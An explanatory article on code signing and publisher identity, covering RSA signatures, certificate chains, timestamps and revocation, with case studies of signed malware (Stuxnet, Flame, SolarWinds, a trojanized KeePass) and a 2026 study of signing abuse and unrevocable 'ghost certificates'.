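# Code signing and publisher identity as a test of software authenticity

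## What a code signature proves

Code signing attaches a digital signature to software so that anyone who receives it can check that it has not changed and see which key signed it. Windows programs, phone apps, device firmware and operating system updates commonly carry such signatures, and some developers now sign machine-learning model files in much the same way. The signature usually comes with a certificate that names a company or a person. Operating systems show that name to users or use it to decide whether a program may run. Microsoft's *Introduction to Code Signing* says the original motive was that downloads lacked the brand and shop that stood behind boxed software.

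Cooper, Regenscheid and colleagues (2018) write in *Security Considerations for Code Signing*, a white paper from the US standards institute NIST and the National Security Agency, that a code signature shows that nobody has modified the code and identifies who controlled it at the moment of signing. Both properties are narrower than what people usually mean by "authentic" software because of how computers make and check signatures.

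### Hashing and signing

Signing starts with a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length, called the hash or digest. The same file always gives the same digest, and changing a single byte gives a different one. With a sound hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a digest.

A digest alone protects very little, because an attacker who replaces a file on a download site can also replace the digest posted beside it. The publisher therefore signs the digest with a private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

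RSA, a signature scheme from 1977 that is still widely used, can be followed by hand if the keys are small. The primes 61 and 53 have the product n = 3233. The public key is n and the exponent 17, and the private exponent is 2753. The two exponents work together because 17 × 2753 = 46,801, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3120, the product of 60 and 52 (each prime minus one). It follows from a theorem of Fermat that raising any number below 3233 to one exponent and the result to the other, keeping only the remainder after division by 3233, gives back the original number.

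Suppose the file's digest is 2790. The publisher computes

2790^2753 mod 3233 = 65

and distributes 65 as the signature. The recipient hashes the file again, gets 2790, and then raises 65 to the 17th power using the public key. Repeated squaring makes this quick:

- 65^2 mod 3233 = 992
- 65^4 mod 3233 = 1232
- 65^8 mod 3233 = 1547
- 65^16 mod 3233 = 789
- 65^17 mod 3233 = 789 × 65 mod 3233 = 2790

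The two numbers agree, so the signature is valid. If someone had altered the file in transit, its digest would be a different number, such as 1144, and the check would fail. To pass the check, the attacker would need a number whose 17th power leaves a remainder of 1144 when divided by the modulus, and the private exponent is used to compute that number.

With numbers this small, an attacker could still forge a signature. Factoring 3233 takes seconds and yields the private exponent, and the attacker could also try every possible signature without factoring. Real keys are far larger. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Code Signing Baseline Requirements* (2026), the industry rules for certificates that operating systems trust by default, set a minimum of 3072 bits for a publisher's RSA key, which makes n about 925 decimal digits long. No published method can factor a well-chosen number of that size.

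Real signers also pad the digest: they embed it in a longer block with a prescribed format before they apply the private exponent. This is necessary because bare RSA lets people create valid signatures without the private key. Anyone can pick 65 as a signature and use the public key to compute 2790, the number it signs. Anyone can also multiply two valid signatures to get a valid signature on the product of the two signed numbers. Hashing and padding make such tricks useless, since the forger would still have to find a file whose padded digest equals the resulting number.

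### From a key to a name

A valid code signature ties a file to a key, but it doesn't show who owns the key. An attacker could generate a new key pair, sign malware with it and claim that the public key belongs to a famous company.

A certificate is a statement, signed by a certificate authority (CA), that binds a public key to a name. To get one, a developer generates a key pair and sends the public key to the CA. The CA checks the applicant's identity, puts the name and public key into a document, and signs it with its own private key. For extended validation certificates, which are stricter, the checks include the company's legal existence, its place of business and the authority of the person applying.

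The recipient now needs the CA's public key, which also comes in a certificate, and another CA may have signed that one. The chain ends at a root certificate, which a root CA signs with its own key. A computer trusts the root because the maker of the operating system put it in the computer's store of trusted roots, and Cooper and colleagues point out that its trustworthiness depends on how that maker installs, stores and manages it. To verify a program, the computer checks the file against the publisher's key, the publisher's certificate against the key of the CA that issued it, and so on up the chain until it reaches a root in its store. The intermediate steps limit the damage from a stolen key. If a thief steals the key of a publisher or an issuing CA, the CA above can revoke that one certificate, whereas a stolen root key leaves every computer that trusts the root exposed until someone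 changes its store.

What the name covers is limited. According to the CA/Browser Forum, a code signing certificate identifies "only the publisher of software" and no particular program, so one certificate can sign any number of files. The named party is whoever takes responsibility for distributing the software, and need not own the copyright. (Some newer systems do without long-lived publisher keys and certify a key for a few minutes on the strength of a login or an automated build.)

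### Expiry, timestamps and revocation

Code signing certificates issued since 1 March 2026 expire after at most 460 days, down from 39 months. A short lifetime limits how long a stolen key can be used to make new signatures that pass verification, and it requires the CA to recheck the publisher periodically. But people install programs for years after release, and without another mechanism, every signature would fail when its certificate expired.

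A timestamp lets computers accept a signature after the publisher's certificate has expired. The publisher sends the signature to a timestamp authority, an independent service with a synchronised clock, which adds the time and signs the result with its own key. A computer that checks the program in 2030 can then confirm that the signature existed in 2026, when the certificate was still valid. The clock has to belong to a third party because a thief with the publisher's key could otherwise write in any date.

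Revoking a certificate withdraws trust in it before it expires. The CA/Browser Forum gives a CA 24 hours to revoke a certificate once it has evidence that someone has compromised the private key, or reasonable assurance that the certificate has signed malicious code. The CA publishes the revocation in a list or through an online service, which computers check when they verify a signature. Revocation can also affect legitimate programs, because the certificate that signed one piece of malware may have signed hundreds of them. The rules therefore let the CA choose the date from which the certificate counts as invalid, and software should still accept anything timestamped earlier.

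Suppose a publisher signs and timestamps a program in March, a thief copies the key on 10 June, and the CA finds out on 1 July. The CA revokes the certificate with effect from 10 June, so the March program still verifies and anything the thief signed fails. If the CA had dated the theft to 20 June, files the thief signed in the preceding ten days would still verify. The 24 hours the CA has to revoke also start only when it learns of the problem, which may be long after the first victim does.

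### Four questions behind one check

Someone looking at a valid signature may want to know any of four things:

- Are the bytes unchanged since signing?
- Whose key signed them?
- Did the named publisher intend to release them?
- Is the software harmless?

Verifying a signature shows whether the signed bytes have changed, and the result is about as certain as anything in computing, provided that the hash function is sound and the checking software works. The main qualification is that the signature may not cover the whole file. Microsoft distinguishes the integrity of the code from the integrity of the file, because its Authenticode format for Windows programs leaves parts of the file unsigned so that a publisher can add signatures and timestamps later. Attackers have exploited such gaps. MITRE's *Subvert Trust Controls* (2020), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, records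 that the hacking group MirrorFace appended encrypted data to digital signatures that still appeared valid.

Verifying a signature identifies the signing key beyond reasonable doubt, but it identifies the key's owner only as well as the certificate authority (CA) did. A certificate may be genuine, and the company it names may appear in a business register, without giving the user any reason to trust the publisher. HermeticWiper, which destroyed data on Ukrainian computers in 2022, carried a legitimate certificate issued to a company called Hermetica Digital Ltd, and the criminal group FIN7 signed its malware with certificates it had bought legally, as MITRE notes.

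Verifying a code signature shows that someone or something used the private key. The owner's intent has to be inferred, because a thief's signature looks exactly like the owner's. For example, the makers of the Stuxnet worm signed a driver with a compromised certificate of the chip company Realtek. The signature correctly identified the key as Realtek's, but Realtek had not released the driver.

An attacker can also get malicious code signed without stealing the key. Between March and May 2020 SolarWinds, a maker of network management software, signed a backdoor called SUNBURST with its own certificate because intruders had injected the code into its development process before the signing step. Cooper and colleagues had listed this route two years earlier, alongside honest mistakes, poor governance and insiders. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier described the general problem in *Why Digital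 Signatures Are Not Signatures* (2000). He wrote that he had signed thousands of documents without once doing the calculation: "I am not signing anything; my computer is." The mathematics covers only the path from the signing computer to the recipient, so it cannot show whether the computer signed what the person intended.

A signature is thus more reliable evidence of a publisher's intent when the publisher guards its signing process well. Cooper and colleagues recommend that publishers consider requiring two people to approve each signature, keep administrators separate from those who submit code, and review the logs of key use. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company does any of this. Since June 2023, however, publishers with publicly trusted certificates have had to keep their private keys in certified hardware built to resist extraction. This makes a key much harder to copy, but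 it would not have helped SolarWinds' customers, because a build system under an attacker's influence can still send files to the hardware to be signed.

A signature is even weaker evidence that the software is harmless. Microsoft writes that Authenticode "cannot guarantee that signed code is safe to run". App stores vet programs before signing them, but when independent developers distribute software themselves, the maker of the operating system does no such vetting and the CA examines the applicant, not the code. Microsoft's early criteria asked applicants to pledge that they would not knowingly distribute viruses, on the theory that people who put their name to code will behave better. That theory has some merit when the name belongs to a firm with a business to lose. But Microsoft's *Everything you need to know about Authenticode Code Signing* notes that a signature from "Bad-Guys-R-Us"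 is no evidence of safety. Code from a well-intentioned publisher can also be dangerous. The malware ZeroCleare installs a signed driver with a known kind of weakness and uses it to get around the operating system's safeguards, so a driver can be dangerous even if it is unaltered, correctly attributed and deliberately released.

In practice, a user who sees a valid signature has to decide whether to trust the publisher rather than the file itself. Users with good reason to trust a company, and to think it protects its keys, can trust a signed copy of its program even from a website they don't trust. If the publisher is unfamiliar, the signature gives them much less reason to trust the program.

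### A lawful fork and a malicious repackage

A program can have a valid signature without being the original author's version. For example, KeePass, a free password manager, is open source, so other developers may modify it and distribute their own versions. If a developer adds a feature and compiles the program, the new file has a different digest, and the original author's signature no longer matches it. The developer can then sign the file with their own certificate. This is allowed because the party named in a certificate need not hold the copyright.

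West and Hassan Nejad (2025), in *Don’t drop password managers (but password managers shouldn’t drop malware)*, describe a campaign that lasted at least eight months and was uncovered by the security company WithSecure. The attackers changed the KeePass source code so that when a user opened a password database, the program also wrote the account names and passwords to a plain text file. They added a loader for Cobalt Strike, a tool for controlling a computer remotely, then recompiled the program and promoted it through search advertisements and look-alike websites. The genuine installer carries a certificate belonging to KeePass's author, while the attackers signed theirs with a valid certificate in the name of S.R.L. INT-MCOM. Other copies bore the names of companies such as MekoGuard Bytemin Information Technology.

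A computer that verifies the fork and the repackage gets the same result for both: the code is unchanged since signing, the certificate chain is intact, and the publisher is someone other than KeePass's author. A user who knew which name to expect could have told that the INT-MCOM copy was not the author's own build, but the same test would have ruled out the legitimate fork. Revocation does eventually distinguish the two, but only after someone has established by other means that the code is malicious. A CA had revoked one of the certificates in this campaign by the time of the report.

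Those other means were slow to expose the altered program. Few antivirus products detected it, and automated test environments tended to miss it because the theft began only when someone opened a password database. WithSecure came across it in February 2025 while investigating a ransomware attack that had already encrypted a European IT provider's servers.

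## Stuxnet's drivers and Windows Authenticode

The altered copies of KeePass carried the names of companies that few users would recognise. The makers of Stuxnet, a worm discovered in June 2010, signed its drivers in the name of Realtek Semiconductor, a large Taiwanese maker of PC components. Stuxnet spread mainly on USB sticks and looked for computers that engineers use to program Siemens industrial controllers. It then changed the controllers' code to sabotage the machinery they ran. Many researchers believe the target was Iran's uranium centrifuges. Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011), by Nicolas Falliere, Liam O Murchu and Eric Chien, counted about 100,000 infected computers by late September 2010, roughly 60% of them in Iran.

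### How Windows checks a signature

Authenticode usually stores the signature inside the file it protects, so the signing tool has to leave three parts of the file out of the hash. According to the documentation of Signify, an open-source library for checking these signatures, these are a checksum in the file's header, the header entry that points to the certificate table, and the certificate table itself. The hash covers all of the program's code and data.

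The signature goes into the certificate table, in a package that also holds the file's digest and the certificates that tie the publisher's key to a legal entity. *Stuxnet/Duqu*, an analysis on Securelist, the research site of the Russian security company Kaspersky, gives the size of Stuxnet's driver Mrxcls.sys as 19,840 bytes unsigned and 26,616 bytes signed, with the same build date for both. The package therefore seems to have taken up almost 7,000 bytes. A publisher can also leave the files unchanged and sign a separate catalog that lists their digests, which is how most driver packages are signed.

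A full check of an embedded signature goes like this:

1. Windows hashes the file again, skipping the same three parts, and compares the result with the digest in the package.
2. It checks the publisher's signature with the public key in the publisher's certificate.
3. It follows the chain of certificates up to a root that it trusts.
4. It checks that the certificates permit code signing. A certificate can list the purposes it is good for, so one that a CA issued for a website fails here.
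5. It compares the dates. With a timestamp, the publisher's certificate must have been valid when the signature was made; without one, it must be valid now.
6. It looks for a revocation, either in a list it has already downloaded or by asking the CA's server.

According to Microsoft's *Time Stamping Authenticode Signatures*, the signing tool puts the timestamp in a part of the package that the publisher's signature doesn't cover. A publisher can therefore add a timestamp after signing. By default, the timestamp remains valid after the certificates of the server that issued it expire, according to Microsoft's *Code Signing FAQ*.

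Because the certificate table isn't hashed, attackers can add data to a signed program, as MirrorFace did. Windows won't run that data directly, but a careless program may read it and treat it as the publisher's. After attacks of this kind in 2013, Microsoft introduced an optional setting that makes Windows reject signatures with anything but zeros in the padding. The setting doesn't affect programs that rely on a catalog.

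Users see very little of this. When they open a signed download, Windows Vista and later versions show a security warning with the publisher's name. If users tick a box to always trust software from that publisher, Windows installs the publisher's drivers without asking again. To see the certificates, users have to open the file's properties and click through several windows.

### Why drivers faced stricter rules

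Drivers let the operating system work with hardware, and many run in the kernel, the core of the system, where code can read or change almost anything on the computer. Stuxnet used two drivers, neither of which controlled a device. Mrxnet.sys hid the worm's files on USB sticks, and Mrxcls.sys injected the worm into other programs whenever the computer started.

Microsoft's *Digital Signatures for Kernel Modules on Systems Running Windows Vista* (2007) announced that 64-bit versions of Vista would not load unsigned kernel code, even for an administrator. The paper gives safety, stability and the protection of copyrighted audio and video as reasons. The kernel recognised a single Microsoft root, but Microsoft had signed "cross-certificates" for the roots of several commercial CAs. A hardware company could therefore buy a certificate from one of them and sign its own drivers. Microsoft tested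 drivers only if the company submitted them to a separate logo programme.

Popular accounts disagree about which versions of Windows required signatures. Randy Abrams of the security company ESET wrote on WeLiveSecurity that Vista only warned about unsigned software of certain types, while Windows 7 required a signature. According to Microsoft's own documents, the requirement depended instead on whether the system was 64-bit or 32-bit.

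| Version of Windows | Treatment of an unsigned kernel driver |
|---|---|
| 2000 and XP | Could load, since the loading rule began with Vista |
| Vista and 7, 32-bit | Could load in most cases |
| Vista and 7, 64-bit | Could not load |
| 10, from version 1607 | Cannot load, and new drivers need Microsoft's own signature, with some exceptions |

The second row is complicated because Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent. The 2007 paper calls driver signatures "not mandatory" on 32-bit systems, but Microsoft's later page *Kernel-Mode Code Signing Requirements* says that 32-bit versions of Vista and later Windows releases require them for drivers that stream protected media and for "boot-start" drivers, which load at the very beginning of startup. Symantec describes Mrxcls.sys as a boot-start driver, so it may have needed a signature on 32-bit Vista or Windows 7, though it certainly did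 not on XP.

The strict 64-bit rule never applied to Stuxnet, which checks early on whether it is running on a 64-bit machine and exits if it is. The first known version, from June 2009, also worked with an unsigned Mrxcls.sys. So the makers probably wanted the signature mainly as a disguise. Abrams thought that a well-known name would keep Windows from warning the user and deter anyone who looked at the certificate. The disguise may also have worked on security products, which often whitelist signed files automatically, according to Securelist's *Myrtus and Guava, Episode 2*.

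Mark Russinovich infected test machines for Microsoft's *Analyzing a Stuxnet Infection with the Sysinternals Tools, Part 1* and noticed that Stuxnet hid its files on USB sticks but left its two drivers visible to his tools. Stuxnet's makers could easily have hidden the drivers too, and he supposed that they trusted the signatures to deflect suspicion. They made one mistake in the drivers' version information, which named Microsoft, while the signatures named Realtek. Symantec analysts found the mismatch unusual but had seen it in legitimate files, so it could not have given the drivers away by itself.

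### The signed drivers of 2010

Someone signed both drivers with Realtek's key on 25 January 2010. The programmer Geoff Chappell gives the date as 26 January in *The MRXCLS.SYS Malware Loader*, a difference that time zones could explain. The first infection that Symantec traced to a version with these drivers dates from 23 March. On 17 June, the Belarusian antivirus company VirusBlokAda found samples that could infect a fully updated Windows 7 computer, as Krebs on Security (2010) reported in July. Opening a folder on an infected USB stick was enough to infect the computer, because of a previously unknown flaw in how Windows displayed shortcut icons.

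Realtek's certificate had expired five days before VirusBlokAda's discovery. Windows still displayed no warning when the worm installed the drivers, according to an advisory from CISA, a US government agency. This is the intended behavior for a timestamped signature. *The Stuxnet Sting* (2010), a post by Microsoft's malware researchers, reports that the CA, Verisign, revoked the certificate on 16 July with Realtek's agreement.

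The next day ESET found another driver, jmidebs.sys, with a signature from a second Taiwanese hardware company, JMicron Technology. Bureau (2010), who announced the find for ESET, reported that the driver had been compiled only three days earlier.

| | Realtek | JMicron |
|---|---|---|
| Driver signed | 25 January 2010 | Date unknown; compiled 14 July 2010 |
| Malware discovered | 17 June 2010 | 17 July 2010 |
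| Certificate expiry | 12 June 2010 | 25 July 2012 |
| Certificate revoked | 16 July 2010 | 22 July 2010 |

Verisign revoked the Realtek certificate 29 days after the first discovery and the JMicron certificate five days after the second. Both delays were well below the 171-day average reported in *Code Signing*, a summary of later research on Windows certificates.

Nobody has found a version of Stuxnet that installs the JMicron driver, although many accounts treat the driver as part of the worm. When Securelist's *Myrtus and Guava, Episode 4* appeared, Kaspersky's customers had encountered the driver only twice, once in Russia and once in Ukraine. By late 2011 Securelist had concluded that it was only indirectly related to Stuxnet and might have belonged to Duqu, a spying program from the same developers, or to another of their projects.

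Bureau could not tell whether the attackers had switched certificates because the first one had been exposed or because they used different ones for different attacks. The expiry date of Realtek's certificate, 12 June, suggests a simpler reason. Any signature made with Realtek's key after that date would fail a full check, because an accurate timestamp would show that the certificate had already expired. The attackers would have needed another certificate for the driver they built in July even if nobody had discovered the first two drivers.

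### What is known about the theft

Verisign had issued both certificates. The signatures were mathematically valid, so whoever made them could use the private keys. Everything beyond that is inference, including the claim that the keys were stolen, because the attackers could have got their files signed without copying a key, as the SolarWinds intruders later did.

One piece of evidence favours a copied key, or at least lasting access. While investigating a Duqu infection in 2011, Securelist's researchers found a near-identical driver, rtniczw.sys, signed with the same Realtek certificate on 18 March 2010. That was 52 days after Stuxnet's drivers were signed, so a single visit to an unattended signing computer would not explain both dates.

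Securelist's *Stuxnet and stolen certificates* suggested that a trojan such as Zeus, which steals certificates along with passwords, had infected both companies, and that the thieves had then used or sold the signing keys. Abrams doubted this because Zeus is used for bank fraud, and its users would mostly want website certificates. In *A mighty fortress is our PKI, Part II*, the security researcher Peter Gutmann (2010) still found the theft of signing keys unsurprising. Several families of malware could steal them, and many developers left their keys unprotected, chose passwords like "password", or wrote the password into their build scripts.

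Other analysts suspected an insider or a burglar, since both companies had offices in the Hsinchu Science Park in Taiwan. Sean Sullivan of F-Secure (2010) wrote in *Another Signed Stuxnet Binary* that his team first suspected a network intrusion, but began to wonder about physical entry when the second certificate turned up. Symantec's dossier also includes a scenario, labelled as speculation, in which someone physically enters both buildings. The shared location is weak evidence because Hsinchu is the centre of Taiwan's chip industry, and an attacker who wanted the names of two trusted Taiwanese hardware companies could easily have broken into two from the same park remotely. At the end of 2011, Securelist still described the origin of the certificates as unknown.

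### What revocation did

The day after Verisign revoked the JMicron certificate, Kaspersky's researchers wrote that the revocation would only stop the attackers from signing more malware. According to Securelist's *Stuxnet signed certificates frequently asked questions*, "the driver will still load without any warning".

In Realtek's case even that effect was small, because the certificate had expired a month before. The effect on existing signatures depended on the revocation date that Verisign chose. Suppose that Realtek itself signed one driver in December 2009 and another in April 2010, that every signature has a timestamp, and that the computer carries out the full check:

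| Signature | Revoked from 16 July 2010 | Revoked from 24 January 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Realtek's own driver, December 2009 | Verifies | Verifies |
| Stuxnet's drivers, 25 January 2010 | Verify | Fail |
| rtniczw.sys, 18 March 2010 | Verifies | Fails |
| Realtek's own driver, April 2010 | Verifies | Fails |
| New malware, 20 July 2010 | Fails, as the certificate had expired | Fails |

Revocation from 16 July changes nothing in this table, because every signature that fails would have failed anyway. The earlier date invalidates Stuxnet's signatures, but also those on any software Realtek had legitimately signed between late January and June. Kaspersky's researchers said existing Realtek and JMicron drivers would keep working, which fits the first column. The same thing happened in 2011 with a Japanese company's key. LinuxSecurity's *Impact of Certificate Revocation on Software Integrity and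 Risks* reports that Windows kept accepting several trojans after the CA had revoked the certificate, because of the revocation date.

The JMicron driver's signature, by contrast, may have had no timestamp, which would explain why Securelist lists its signing date as unknown. If so, a computer that had received notice of the revocation should have rejected the signature, whatever revocation date Verisign chose.

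Revocation has an effect only if the computer learns of it. Russinovich's test machine still showed Realtek as the signer months later because, he explained, it was offline and could not reach the revocation servers. He implies that a connected machine would have flagged the drivers, but he doesn't report trying one, and this seems to conflict with the first column of the table. Stuxnet's real targets were in a similar position, since the computers that program industrial controllers often have no internet connection. Drivers also load during startup, before most computers are online, and Microsoft's 2007 paper describes how the kernel compares digests at that point but doesn't mention checking for revocations. Even a failed check would often not have stopped the driver on the 32-bit systems that Stuxnet infected.

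Entrust, another CA, advises dating a revocation to before the compromise, but nobody knew when the attackers got Realtek's key. They had it by 25 January 2010, but they could have taken it months earlier and signed other malware that no one has found. The earlier the CA dates the revocation, the more legitimate software it invalidates. Entrust suggests that publishers change their keys and certificates often, so that each one covers less software.

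Gutmann argued that Verisign should not have revoked the certificates if Realtek and JMicron had used them for 64-bit drivers. Many computers depended on those drivers, and 64-bit Windows would refuse to load a driver whose signature it rejected. JMicron made drive controllers, so a computer that could not load their driver might be unable to read its disk. Kaspersky's list of safe software contained 124 programs with JMicron's signature. Because the worm had done relatively little damage and antivirus products already detected it, Gutmann thought that revocation could easily do more harm than good, and he called such certificates "too widely-used to revoke". Kaspersky's researchers had at first made a similar point, writing that recalling a certificate from a company like Realtek "simply isn't feasible".

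Gutmann was asking what could happen, and he reported no broken machines. He guessed that patchy revocation checking would leave many systems using the certificates as before. The danger he described is greatest when a CA backdates the revocation or when legitimate drivers lack timestamps. Verisign seems to have avoided backdating and so left Stuxnet's timestamped signatures unaffected. In practice, antivirus updates and Microsoft's 2 August patch for the shortcut flaw protected users.

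Microsoft later made stolen company keys less useful for signing malicious drivers. Since Windows 10 version 1607, released in 2016, hardware companies have had to submit new kernel drivers to Microsoft for its signature. A thief with a company's key would therefore also have to get the driver through Microsoft's portal, except in the cases where Microsoft's *Driver Signing Policy* still allows the older kind of signature.

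### Flame's forged certificate

The makers of Flame, targeted malware that became public in 2012, obtained a code signing certificate that chained to a Microsoft root without stealing anyone's key. They exploited a service that issued certificates for Terminal Server licences and signed them using MD5, an old hash function for which researchers had learned to construct collisions, or different inputs with the same digest. Microsoft's *Flame malware collision attack explained* (2012) describes how an ordinary certificate from this service could already sign code that older versions of Windows accepted. Vista and later versions rejected the certificate because it contained a field marked "critical" that they did not understand. The attackers therefore prepared two certificates with the same MD5 digest, an ordinary one for the service to sign and a forged one that placed the critical field inside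 an obsolete field that Windows ignored. They had to predict the serial number and validity dates that the service would put into the ordinary certificate, and they could estimate the serial number by requesting other certificates first. Once the service had signed the ordinary certificate, its signature was also valid on the forgery, which worked on all versions of Windows. Microsoft responded with an emergency update that invalidated every certificate authority in the licensing system, past and present. It could do this because the system existed to manage licences, and existing licences kept working. The replacement system used the hash function SHA-1 and a separate root that Windows computers did not trust, and its certificates no longer permitted code signing.

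## Three million signed malicious files: a 2026 study

The Stuxnet case involved the certificates of two companies. Such cases are hard to count across all Windows software because no public list of code signing certificates exists, and researchers have to extract the certificates from signed files. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues presented *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* at a security conference in February 2026. For the paper, they assembled the largest collection so far, 3,216,113 malicious Windows files with an Authenticode signature of some kind. Most of the signatures were invalid and would not have passed Windows' checks. But publicly trusted CAs had issued 11,797 certificates that were used to sign malware, and had revoked only 2,072 of them (17.56%).

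### Where the files came from

The researchers downloaded every file that VirusShare, a public malware repository, released between October 2020 and October 2024. Only 176,968 of these 6.9 million files were signed Windows programs. An unnamed security company supplied another 3,828,744 from its customers' computers and from exchanges with other vendors. The oldest of these dated from 2006. That company therefore supplied about 96% of the signed files.

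After removing duplicates, the researchers scanned every file with VirusTotal, a service that runs dozens of antivirus engines, and kept those that at least three engines flagged as malicious. Raising or lowering that threshold by one changed the number of files kept by less than half a percent.

More than half of the remaining files were unwanted programs rather than malware in the strict sense. Such programs, which include adware and installers that bundle other software, annoy users or weaken their privacy, and their makers often buy certificates openly. To separate them from malware, the researchers adapted a method that Kotzias, Matic and colleagues introduced in *Certified PUP* (2015). They searched the labels that 11 engines gave each file for 13 keywords, such as "adware" and "toolbar", and counted the file as an unwanted program if at least half of the engines used one of them. This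 gave 1,885,275 unwanted programs. The other 1,330,838 files counted as malware, including any with vague labels.

### Five types of abuse

The researchers sorted the collection's 43,286 certificates by how the attacker had got the signature. They began with SignTool, Microsoft's program for making and checking signatures. They called a signature invalid if it didn't match the file or if SignTool couldn't find one in the proper format. If the signature matched but the certificate chain ended in a root that Windows doesn't trust, they called the certificate untrusted.

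All the other files carried signatures from keys that a publicly trusted CA had certified. To find out how attackers had got these keys, the researchers used the reason codes that CAs can add to their revocation lists when they revoke certificates. They took "key compromise" to mean that the attacker had stolen the key, or at least had access to the publisher's signing computer. They took "privilege withdrawn" to mean that the attacker had got the certificate from the CA under a false name, and they looked that name up in OpenCorporates, a large database of company registrations. They assumed that the attacker had stolen the company's identity if it was listed and had invented the company if it wasn't. They then extended each label to other malware-signing certificates that had the same public key or a similar name.

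For malware alone, the result was:

| Type of abuse | Malware files | Certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid signature | 1,092,762 | 15,539 |
| Untrusted certificate | 9,872 | 7,989 |
| Trusted certificate, stolen key | 7,010 | 238 |
| Trusted certificate, stolen identity | 2,933 | 184 |
| Trusted certificate, fake identity | 1,071 | 114 |
| Trusted certificate, cause unknown | 217,469 | 11,261 |

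(A file with two signatures can count twice, and so can a certificate.)

Invalid signatures account for 82% of the malware. An attacker can produce one without a key by copying a legitimate program's signature onto another file. Windows then warns of an unknown publisher, but the copied signature can stop antivirus software from detecting the file. Kim, Kwon and Dumitras, in *Certified Malware* (2017), attached two copied signatures to each of five known ransomware samples. Of the antivirus products that had recognised the originals, 34 missed at least one of the ten altered files.

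About one in six malware files had a signature from a publicly trusted certificate. When a user opens such a file, Windows shows a verified publisher, as it does for legitimate software.

### How long the signatures lasted

SignTool still accepted 91,346 of these 228,206 files (40%) with revocation checks included. The CAs had not revoked the certificates used to sign 178,376 of the files, so roughly half of those must have failed for another reason. Most likely, the certificate had expired and the file had no timestamp.

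Zhao and colleagues found that CAs mostly wait for others to report abuse, so they may never have heard about many of the certificates in the study. The revocation rate of 17.56% therefore doesn't measure how often CAs act on reports. Revocations were also much more common among certificates issued since 2019. The rate may also be somewhat too low. In *The Broken Shield*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2018) saw CAs add 278 certificates to their revocation lists and later remove them. One CA explained that its system had wrongly dropped certificates once they expired. Anyone who downloads such a list afterwards will count those certificates as never revoked.

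Files signed with stolen keys took an average of 66 days from the date in their timestamp to their first detection on VirusTotal, compared with 25 days for stolen identities and 39 for fake ones. Malware signed in the name of an established company would plausibly escape notice for longer, especially since 78% of the stolen certificates were still used to sign harmless software after the theft. But a few extreme cases can dominate an average. Kotzias and colleagues measured how long timestamped files took to reach VirusTotal and found a mean of 19.8 days but a median of 1.3, because some files took years. The 2026 study gives no medians, so the typical file signed with a stolen key may also have been detected within days. The averages also exclude malware that no engine has ever detected, which makes them too low.

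### Badly set revocation dates

Zhao and colleagues could check the CA's choice of revocation date for 1,354 certificates that had signed timestamped files. For 322 of them (24%), the CA set the date after the first malicious signature, so the signatures on 2,792 malicious files stayed valid.

For 941 certificates, the CA avoided the problem with a "hard" revocation, which sets the revocation date at or before the start of the certificate's validity and so invalidates everything ever signed with the certificate. All 322 errors must therefore be among the other 413 certificates. When CAs tried to find the right date partway through a certificate's life, they chose one that was too late 78% of the time.

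Hard revocation harms no legitimate software when the attacker obtained the certificate by fraud and has signed only malware with it, but after a theft it also invalidates every program the victim signed with the certificate. Kim and colleagues report that the revocation date for Realtek's certificate was the day Stuxnet was signed, so the only legitimate files it invalidated were those Realtek had signed later. This suggests that Verisign did backdate the revocation after all, either when it revoked the certificate or afterwards.

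The industry has not settled how to choose the revocation date. Notes of a CA/Browser Forum (2023) discussion describe backdating as an important tool for code signing but add that the internet standard for revocation lists does not allow it. Later that year the group passed *Ballot CSC-18* (2023), which set stricter rules for revoking certificates after a key theft or the signing of suspect code. According to the CA/Browser Forum's *2026-03-12 Minutes of the Code Signing Certificate Working Group* (2026), Microsoft told members that the rules still lacked clear guidance on when and how quickly to backdate, and that it had nearly finished a proposal. At the same meeting, a representative of the CA Sectigo said that CAs are not malware experts and may not have enough time to get outside analysis before the deadlines.

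### Ghost certificates

Some certificates can no longer be revoked by the CA that issued them. Suppose a CA issues a publisher's certificate from an intermediate certificate that is valid until 2022. In 2020 an attacker uses the publisher's key to sign and timestamp malware, and in 2026 a researcher reports it. To revoke the publisher's certificate, the CA must add it to a signed revocation list. By default, Windows accepts the list only if it is signed with the intermediate certificate's private key. That certificate has expired, and the CA may have destroyed the key because a European standard requires this. The CA then can't publish a revocation that Windows will accept, and the timestamp keeps the malware's signature valid indefinitely.

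Zhao and colleagues call these "ghost certificates". They found that 3,789 of the 9,725 unrevoked malware-signing certificates (39%) met the conditions. In most cases the issuing certificate had expired, and in 411 the CA had gone out of business. One ghost certificate had signed more than 60 harmless files before it signed malware, including a sample linked to the hacking group APT27.

The count comes from the revocation lists, and the researchers describe only one large CA confirming that it could not revoke certificates they had reported. Outsiders cannot easily check the rest, because the researchers published only the 2,072 revoked certificates for fear that attackers might exploit the others. But the mechanism is plausible, and the number of ghosts will grow because every intermediate certificate eventually expires.

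Kim and colleagues had found a related failure in 2017, when 13 revocation lists were unreachable throughout several months of monitoring. One list's web domain was up for sale. Windows usually accepts an otherwise valid signature when revocation data is missing, so a file signed with a revoked certificate can pass as valid if the list is unavailable.

Users can still block ghost certificates through Windows' own store of untrusted certificates. Kotzias and colleagues published their blacklist in a form that users could install there, but it protects only the computers on which someone installs it. Zhao and colleagues recommend that Windows accept revocation lists signed with a separate key, which CAs could replace when it expires.

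### Several certificates under similar names

An attacker who loses one certificate can switch to another. To identify certificates with the same owner, the researchers grouped those that shared a public key or had similar names, and used the language model GPT-4 to judge whether two names referred to the same company. They included unwanted programs in this analysis. Of 23,252 trusted certificates, 13,747 (59%) belonged to an owner with more than one certificate.

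The names usually differed in small ways. In 35% of cases the abbreviation for the company type changed, for example from LLC to its Russian equivalent OOO, and in another 35% only the capitalization did. One applicant replaced the capital I in "SOLUTIONS" with a lowercase L, which looks the same in many fonts. Others used a special space character that looks the same as an ordinary space.

Many of these groups may have innocent explanations. A company that renews its certificate every year soon has several, and different clerks may write its name differently. Of the 226 public keys that appeared in more than one certificate, 185 were reused for ordinary reasons, either renewal or a pair of signatures for old and new versions of Windows. Deliberate evasion is clearer in the 315 groups where CAs had revoked some malware-signing certificates and left others active. In one group, an antivirus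 engine first detected the malware in June 2021 and Sectigo revoked the two earliest certificates. The attacker then obtained 16 more from Sectigo, which revoked only seven.

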